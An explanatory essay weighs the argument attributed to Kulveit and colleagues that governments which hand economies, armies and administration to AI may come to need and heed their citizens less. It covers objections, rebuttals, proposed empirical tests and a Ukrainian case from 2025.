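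AI could make governments much less dependent on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand more of their economies, armies and administration to AI because they fear falling behind rivals that do. Taxes on AI companies would replace taxes on wages, and machines would replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments could have less and less reason to care about the public even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

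Suppose a country produces 100 and spends 40 on its people, which leaves 60 for weapons and investment. If people do most of the work, cutting their share to 10 might halve production and leave only 40. If machines do the work, production stays at 100 and the same cut leaves 90. A government that feared conquest would then have 50% more for weapons and investment if it neglected its citizens. In Tilly's history, the threat of war made rulers bargain with their people, but with capable enough machines the same threat could encourage rulers to do without their people.

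The main reply is that competition between states has rarely been so strict. If strength has had little to do with survival since 1816, governments can afford to spend money on things that don't win wars. Costa Rica, for example, has survived since abolishing its army in 1948. AI could also reduce the share of production needed to support the population. If production in the example rose to 1,000, spending 40 on the population would take 4 per cent. And if AI obeys its owners, voters who control their government today could use AI to stay in control. Similarly, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

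*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects instead that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. Mass unemployment or unrest might lead people to stop that progress while they still have the power to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters could keep their influence so easily. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to write laws that few people understood, and automated police forces would make protest less effective. If only some countries protected human influence, the countries where people had the least influence might have the most powerful economies. Norway is also an imperfect counterexample, since its people still do most of its work and pay much of its tax.

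The reply is most convincing for a state with nuclear weapons or friendly neighbours. A buffer state facing a likely invasion has much less freedom to put its citizens' comfort first.

Researchers could test the two views by comparing similar countries under different levels of threat. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the more threatened countries should hand authority to AI sooner and then give their citizens less attention. Researchers could also check whether public spending and political rights decline where taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. Future wars may show whether armies that keep people in charge of decisions lose to armies that don't.

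Ukraine offers an early but ambiguous case. In July 2025, its parliament curbed the independence of two anti-corruption agencies, then reversed the decision within ten days after protests at home and objections from the European Union. Citizens still had influence in a state fighting for its survival, but that state needed them as soldiers and taxpayers, and it needed European money. The evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be much stronger if a threatened government gave way to its people after machines had taken over their work.
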